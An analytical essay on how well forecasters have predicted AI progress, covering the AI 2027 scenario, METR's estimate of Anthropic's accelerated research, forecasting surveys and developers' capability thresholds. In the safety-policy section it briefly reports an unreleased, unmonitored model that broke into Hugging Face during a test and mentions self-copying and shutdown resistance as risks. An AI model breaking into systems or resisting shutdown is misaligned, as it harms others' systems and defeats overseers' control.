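The fairest comparison is with the authors' actual expectations, which were slower than the AI 2027 scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, when AI research rapidly accelerates itself, had already moved to 2028, and others on the team had later dates. Progress at three-quarters of the speed of this deliberately fast scenario may be close to the team's central forecast.

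The narrative predictions have had mixed accuracy. The authors think the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They also predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies into a national project in mid-2026, but there is no sign of that.

### The acceleration the AI Futures model missed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the change largely to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The group updated the model again in August 2026, with three forecasters each supplying their own settings. Kokotajlo's settings, the boldest of the three, gave a less than 4% chance that by November AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times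 as fast as it would otherwise be.

On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a factor of 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They estimated that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged it to be well behind.

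Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland at once moved their dates earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, all three expected one during 2027. The other two moved further than Kokotajlo. Their August medians for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, suggest that in under three months Halstead's forecast moved by more than a year and Lifland's by more than two years. All three also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

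To get a date from the model, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In these, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth. But the futures that met these conditions were very unlikely under the model, and if it failed to predict the acceleration because its structure is wrong, they have the same faulty structure. The group could not firmly establish what had gone wrong, which is partly why it also used simpler extrapolations.

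When an event given a 4% chance is reported to have happened, a forecaster can doubt either the forecast or the report. Someone who fully trusted the August model would start at 4%. To raise that to 50%, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if AI had sped up progress that much as if it had not. If they were only five times as likely, the probability would rise to about 17%.

The public evidence does not seem that strong. METR's estimate rests largely on material that Anthropic redacted, and METR says that much of this material has several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI were responsible for 80% of that 1.4 speed-up, its contribution would be a factor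 of 1.3 rather than 1.7, and the August model would have had much less to explain.

So Lifland and colleagues must have trusted their model much less than its 4% implied. That was reasonable, because Lifland had said in August that the model might contain unknown mistakes, though he had expected them to make its dates too early. Data from other companies still support that expectation, notably the slow progress Naam found in OpenAI's agents. Anthropic may be moving ahead of the other companies, or benchmark scores may be improving faster than performance on real work. Too little data has been published to tell.

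### Why forecasters miss changes of slope

Forecasters can detect a change in a trend's slope only some time after it happens, and by then any forecast that assumed the old rate is badly wrong. Suppose horizons start doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven. Six months later, the best model's horizon is 1.75 times what the old trend predicts, a difference well within METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6. After a year it is three times the prediction, and after two years more than nine times.

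The change that threw off METR's forecast had probably begun before METR made it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested which curves best predict data left out of the fit. It found that progress had sped up on three of four metrics, including METR's time horizons and the ECI. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. OpenAI had released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Kwa and colleagues noticed that progress might have sped up that year, but they had only a few reasoning models to compare with five years of older models.

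Estimates of the doubling time caught up gradually. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By January 2026, METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was down to 89 days.

Forecasters who try to anticipate such changes have not done obviously better. Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw good arguments for very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, because companies were putting far more computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). GPT-5 managed a little over two hours. The eight-hour horizon came six months later, so the reasoning was sound but predicted it too early. At the start of 2026, the same reasoning suggested a slowdown, since reinforcement learning had become a large share of the cost of training and the computing power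 spent on it could not keep multiplying as before. METR's November estimate, however, shows no return to doubling every seven months.

Large changes in the rate of progress also seem to be rare. Astral Codex Ten counts only two in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. A forecaster who assumes each year that the current rate will continue will therefore usually be right, but will miss these changes, which is when a warning matters most.

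## How did the same forecasters do on both kinds of question?

The track records for milestones and trends are hard to compare because different people made the forecasts, in different years, about problems of different difficulty. Christiano and Yudkowsky were betting on the olympiad up to four years ahead, while Cotra forecast a time horizon less than a year ahead. If one of these forecasts turned out better, the question format may not be the reason. A few studies remove some of these differences by asking the same people both kinds of question at the same time.

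### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and the AI Futures Project ran the most useful of these. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the exact questions, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. They expected faster progress than most AI researchers did, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

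Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark. Two of these, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, test research and programming. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld of everyday jobs on a computer, and FrontierMath of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. A miss of ten points matters more if the score barely moved, so the table divides each miss by the change that took place:

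share missed = |forecast − result| ÷ |result − starting score|

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 2% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 6% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 27% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 43% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which scores rose so much, but much of the best one's accuracy was luck. On 20 December, in the middle of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The 40% in the table combines the forecasts of both groups, and neither group's median was nearly as close to the result.

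The starting scores are also debatable. Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the SWE-bench record after o3, and measured from that score, the crowd's forecast missed by 77% of the remaining change. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem. For Cybench, they told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The low starting score probably explains part of the Cybench miss, which was the largest. Epoch AI found two further reasons in the forecasters' comments. Some did not extrapolate the trend at all, and many expected companies not to disclose high hacking scores.

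The reported result can also change, as it did for OSWorld. Epoch AI first put it at 66.3%, which would make the forecast error 15%, and corrected it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from rather different tests.

### Four questions about OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI rates its models from low to critical for several kinds of danger. In the survey's yes-or-no questions, respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

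| Area | Rise | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Annulled |

The average Brier score of the three median answers that counted is:

[(0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²] ÷ 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

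Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. At first glance, then, the same people who forecast benchmarks well did no better than that on risk ratings.

Three questions are too few to support that conclusion. Even if 60%, 30% and 65% had been exactly the right probabilities, the expected score would have been 0.23, hardly better than 0.26. The annulled question could have changed the result in either direction, since the crowd's average over four questions would have been 0.23 with a No and 0.28 with a Yes. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety policy in April 2025, so nobody could say whether the rating would have risen.

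In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to annul the weapons question too, because the new policy defined that category differently. They later resolved it as Yes. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which the company had rated "high" for biological risk in July, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The decision to resolve the question affected the crowd's score more than anything the forecasters knew. If the organisers had annulled it, the crowd would have had two questions and a Brier score of 0.14, and a reader would have concluded that it was rather good at forecasting such questions.

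Epoch AI also looked at why people gave the weapons question only a 30% chance. A model could earn the "high" rating either by helping an expert invent a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training make a weapon at all. Many respondents argued, apparently correctly, that the first was too hard. Their mistake was to doubt that models would give novices meaningful help.

### Revenue and public concern

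The survey's last two questions asked for numbers, and the crowd did badly on both. It expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue times twelve) to rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion. Revenue actually reached $30.4 billion, so the forecast missed 56% of the increase, a larger share than on any benchmark. This was partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure was outdated. But Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth respondents had in mind would have produced at most $19.2 billion.

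The other question was what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share rose from about 0.45% to 0.625%, while the median forecast was 2%. The forecast was off by nearly eight times the actual change.

The trend-metric format doesn't explain why the benchmark forecasts were good. Revenue is also a trend metric, and forecasters had past data for both revenue and test scores. Epoch AI suspects that people did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer.

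Some respondents chose to add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the results fit this explanation. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, with an average of 81%. The figure was 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue. These percentages are weaker evidence of calibration than the number of respondents suggests, because all 149 ranges for RE-Bench, for example, were checked against the same result.

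### How format alone changes the verdict

The numeric forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect. If the survey had instead asked whether the best score would reach 40%, a forecaster whose median was 40% would have had to give a probability of 50%, and would have scored no better than a guess.

For Cybench, how good a forecast looks depends on where the question writer sets the threshold. Suppose an imaginary forecaster predicted a bell curve centered on the crowd's median of 62%, with an 80% chance that the score would be between 45% and 79%. The actual score was 82%.

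| Will the best score exceed... | Forecaster's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%? | 82% | Yes | 0.03 |
| 62%? | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 75%? | 16% | Yes | 0.70 |
| 85%? | 4% | No | 0.002 |

The forecaster has the same beliefs in every row, but looks excellent, ignorant or badly wrong depending on where the threshold is. OpenAI's risk levels are also thresholds, and nobody set them to test forecasters fairly.

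### Cotra's answers

Cotra took the survey on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced, and came third. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating every benchmark score except FrontierMath, doing fine on the risk levels, and expecting revenue of only about $17 billion. The crowd, forecasting within weeks of Cotra, mostly erred in the opposite direction on the benchmarks and was too low on four of the five. The main error they shared was underestimating the growth in revenue.

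Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow another comparison, because they covered both the 24-hour time horizon and ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. Cotra gave a chance of about 80% to five of the tasks, such as organising a child's birthday party and solving the hardest olympiad problem, and about 20% to five harder ones, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra judged that by 13 August AI had clearly done two of the five likely tasks. It had solved the olympiad problem and finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might. It had probably also produced a passable visual novel. Whether it had done the birthday party task was unclear, and it was close to producing a coherent four-minute video. Four of the unlikely tasks were still undone, and the fifth was the ambiguous mathematics paper. Whether that paper counts changes the average Brier score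 over the ten tasks by 0.06. That is a large change, because forecasts of 80% and 20% would score 0.04 if every likely task were done and every unlikely task were not.

Cotra estimates that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than forecast. In March, Cotra came to expect a time horizon of 100 hours, which would take 4.3 doublings instead of the 2.3 forecast, so progress on that metric would be nearly twice as fast as forecast. For this forecaster and this year, the milestone forecasts were therefore more accurate than the forecast for the best-known metric, the reverse of what the 2025 survey seems to show. The evidence is weak, because nobody has measured a 100-hour horizon and Cotra graded the tasks with help from two AI models that disagreed about some of them. Cotra also notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

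A yes-or-no score doesn't reflect how quickly a milestone was reached. A model finished the Pokémon game in June, but the forecast gets the same Brier score as if the model had finished on December 31.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger study over a longer period. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions, mostly about world events. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

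Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

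Experts and superforecasters both did worst on the olympiad gold, the only milestone in the table. Experts gave the three benchmark results an average probability of 30%, three and a half times what they gave the gold, and for superforecasters the ratio was about five. This is weak evidence that milestones are harder to forecast, because the probability of a benchmark score depends on how wide a range of scores counts as the outcome, whereas a gold medal is a single event. The comparison also relies on just one milestone, and Christiano had given it much the same chance as the experts.

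On both kinds of question, everyone expected slower progress than AI made. The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so general caution does not explain their AI forecasts, and the subject seems to have mattered more than the question format. For example, superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

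The tournament also included questions about the inputs to AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists one on how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Companies rarely publish such figures, so a question about this kind of metric can be as hard to resolve as one about a badly worded milestone.

Across the 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat the formula. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which simple rules predict well, so this result may not carry over to AI.

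### Accuracy and views on danger

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and the risks of catastrophe they forecast by 2100, so trusting the most accurate forecasters would do little to settle how high those risks are.

The 2025 survey results were similar. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland notes that respondents' median date for machines that outdo humans at every cognitive task was 2030, and that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest the world is on course for that date. But respondents who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better than the rest, by a margin that could easily be chance. Accurate benchmark forecasts are compatible with an earlier or later date, because people also disagree about how much benchmarks matter.

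### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since summer 2025. The institute has reported early results, and so has a panel member, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
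| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All four forecasts look too low, though the evidence is weakest for programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* takes the programming result from a set of problems that changes every quarter, and a reader commented there that the set had only 15 problems. If so, the jump to 33% means that one model solved five of them.

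LEAP also asked the same people milestone questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The median forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although the solution came 14 years before the deadline.

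Todd's 7% forecast for the Millennium problems by the end of 2027 scores 0.86. Todd did better on LEAP's numerical questions, with three of five results inside the stated range or on course for it. Both misses were large and on benchmarks. Todd expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. The low Millennium forecast came partly from that error and partly from a belief that new insights would be much harder than difficult problems with known answers.

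The most revealing comparison uses a single metric. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that asked about METR's 80% time horizon in both formats. Asked for a number, the median expert expected it to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Asked for a date, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. The doubling times implied by these answers are far apart:

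- from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or about seven months each;
- from 3.4 to 8 hours is another 1.2 doublings, spread over three to four years, or at least 29 months each.

When asked for a number, experts roughly continued METR's old trend, but the dates they gave implied that growth would slow at least fourfold as soon as the year ended. Some may have had a reason to expect a plateau, and the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people. More likely, many never worked out what one answer implied for the other. Superforecasters, who answered 3.5 hours and 2028, were more consistent.

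The forecast of the number has held up better than the forecast of the date. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there requires less than one and a half doublings, which would take five months at METR's fast rate and ten at its slow one.

LEAP's broadest milestones have their own weakness because they depend on the panel's future opinions. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the middle estimate for the year is 2050. Another question asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that the published results treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will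 be slow could still answer 20% if they expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test of question format would use the same outcome for both formats. A random half of the forecasters would predict METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2027, and the other half would predict whether it will be at least 24 hours. Each forecaster would answer only one question, because anyone who answers both will adjust one answer to fit the other. The 2025 survey compared forecasts of benchmark scores with forecasts of a company's risk ratings, so it mixed the effect of format with any difference in how hard test scores and real events are to predict.

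Both halves need the same lead time and several thresholds, fixed in advance, so that no single lucky or unlucky line decides the outcome. They also need a common score. Averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold provides one, which statisticians call the continuous ranked probability score. For a percentage it is:

score = (1/100) × ∫ (F(x) − 1[result ≤ x])² dx, with x from 0 to 100

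Here *F*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gives to a result of *x* or lower, and the bracket is 1 if the result was that low and 0 if it wasn't. The imaginary Cybench forecaster scores 0.13. Someone certain that the record would stay at 35% scores 0.47, which is worse, so the forecaster clearly knew something. It is harder to tell whether they did better than extending the past trend, so the test needs a trend line as a baseline. In LEAP, for example, the experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Extending METR's long-run trend from 1.5 hours in April gives 3.7 hours, so the experts' forecast added nothing to the trend.

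Finally, the test needs far more questions than anyone has used. Suppose the difference in score within a matched pair typically varies by 0.25 from pair to pair. Detecting an average difference of 0.05 between the formats would then require about 100 pairs, and more if a single model release settles many of them at once. The 2025 survey had five benchmarks and three usable risk questions.

Nobody seems to have compared how the same forecasters do on milestone questions and on matching numerical ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of how each type of forecaster does, but does not propose matching numerical questions. In the tournament behind Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the same professionals answer yes-or-no and numerical questions, but on subjects such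 as petrol prices, and Metaculus built the tournament to compare people with bots. The AI Digest's survey for 2026 covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, which are all quantities. LEAP's two questions on the 80% time horizon come closest to a matched pair, but the first does not resolve until the end of December 2026.

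## What do safety policies use to decide when to act?

AI developers' safety policies rely mostly on milestones. A capability threshold is in effect a milestone question, and a developer whose model reaches the threshold is supposed to add safeguards. Misjudging whether a model has reached it can lead the developer to release a dangerous model or hold back a useful one.

The table summarizes one threshold per area from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

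| Developer | Biology | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | None | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical: does research better than humans, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
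| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI sets two levels in each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High generally needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

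The policies define some of their vague terms with numbers. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has a second biological threshold, for novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist whose skills perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. For biology, OpenAI also compares a model's help with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a model can't be judged harmless merely because rival models already give the same help.

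None of these thresholds comes with a named test and a pass mark. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. A forecasting platform would probably reject a question about whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds, because it would lack resolution criteria.

### Who decides

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, usually learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the company's case depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee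 oversees the process. Google DeepMind also leaves the decision to internal bodies.

All three companies therefore judge their own milestones, and their incentives differ from one milestone to another. OpenAI, for example, had publicly set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced in its first report on research acceleration that it had done so. People could reasonably disagree, because the agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which some managers would accept from an intern and others would not.

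The intern was a goal rather than a safety threshold. OpenAI's framework defines the High level for self-improvement as giving every researcher an assistant as good as a strong mid-career research engineer, which is presumably a higher bar than the intern. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to announce the intern early, but if it also wants to avoid delays, it has a reason to wait before announcing that a model has reached the High level.

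### When tests can't rule a danger out

A threshold is easy to apply while models fail the tests, because a model that can't do the component tasks almost certainly can't do the dangerous task they make up. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model can combine the components, so they can't show whether it can do the whole task. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by then, and the company kept its "low" risk rating with less conviction.

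Other evidence can be weak. For its February Risk Report, Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used its model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a No. METR thought the report did not establish its conclusion that the risk was very low, and agreed with that conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

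Metaculus can annul a question when its criteria stop working, but a company with a finished model still has to decide what to do with it, so the result depends on what the company does by default. OpenAI treated doubt as a reason to act in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After several days of testing its Astra model, it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had enough evidence to classify Astra as its first Critical model.

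The opposite default, which treats a model as below the threshold until someone proves otherwise, favours release whenever tests are inconclusive. gentic.news makes this criticism of Anthropic's biological thresholds, although the company has not always followed that default. In 2025 it strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed them. It later judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, but added protections against novel weapons anyway. That was prudent, but the threshold did not determine the decision.

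In November 2026 Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because testers can't safely ask a model to design a new pandemic agent and then check whether it works, so they must measure related skills. Modest gains in each skill can turn a project that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds, as in a 32-step cyberattack.

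### How companies revise their thresholds

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The biggest change came in February, with version 3.0. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company had originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not commit to doing alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

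Later changes were smaller but still affect whether a threshold counts as met. In April Anthropic clarified what it meant by a doubling of AI progress and described the edit as minor. The August Risk Report lists further updates to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts the new research wording but objects that the weapons threshold now covers only models that substitute for scarce experts. A model that made such weapons easier to build in some other way might not count, so No answers from before and after the change are not quite comparable.

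Mowshowitz also finds it odd that Anthropic leaves hacking out of its core threats. Anthropic appears to do so because it thinks cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough.

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it also split up "model autonomy". It set High and Critical levels for self-improvement, but made a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources a research topic without levels. It is reasonable for OpenAI to set thresholds only for dangers it can measure, but this leaves loss of human control, the hardest to measure, without its own threshold.

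In August 2026 OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the Astra results and to an unreleased model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated the model's capabilities. Thresholds don't help if the company misjudges which models to monitor. The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power.

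OpenAI is moving towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and says OpenAI is still writing the framework. Anthropic also wants developers to argue for safety instead of following a fixed list of levels and measures. Such arguments can cover dangers that nobody foresaw in 2023, but Anthropic admits that people may disagree widely about what makes a good one.

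### A threshold set on a trend

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is partly numerical. The company counts it as met if AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, or if it expects them to, and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research. The earlier rate is the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to progress.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two years' worth of baseline progress into one year. In its example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold (3³), which is three years' worth of their normal progress in one year.

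The speed-up in researchers' work must be larger still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour:

labour speed-up = (algorithm speed-up)²

A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms then takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly guesses that it takes about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The model is very simple, but it explains why even a doubling of overall progress could mean that AI has transformed research.

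OpenAI's trend threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. To meet it, OpenAI would have to make an improvement in about 4 weeks that took about 20 weeks in 2024. A company progressing twice as fast as in 2024 would need about 10 weeks, so it could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

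The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes every developer's models. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

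METR estimates that the overall rate for well-specified tasks is about twice the old one, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

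METR could disclose its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Without those details, outsiders cannot check why METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration.

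Bot Mutiny also lists facts that bear on METR's independence. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

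### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The index alone gives 1.9, and the interval includes values on both sides of 2. METR's overall estimate is about 2. But Anthropic's threshold requires only that the company observe or expect a doubling, and that AI plausibly explain much of it. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, interprets it as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold. That same week, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

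The baseline is debatable too. It should come from a period when AI contributed little, but METR's runs until October 2025, when programmers were already using coding agents. If those agents had sped up research, the true acceleration is larger than the measured one. METR also considers whether progress in the earlier period was unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. And if Lewis is right that capability has no natural unit, whether progress is "twice as fast" depends partly on the index used to measure it.

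METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Crossing such a threshold is a reason to prepare, though the harm may still be some way off.

Anthropic's policy does not require an automatic pause at this point. The company plans ambitious security research and much closer monitoring of its AI development, and it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model. It promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, in which case the delay would last until it has a strong safety argument.

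### Bright lines or trends?

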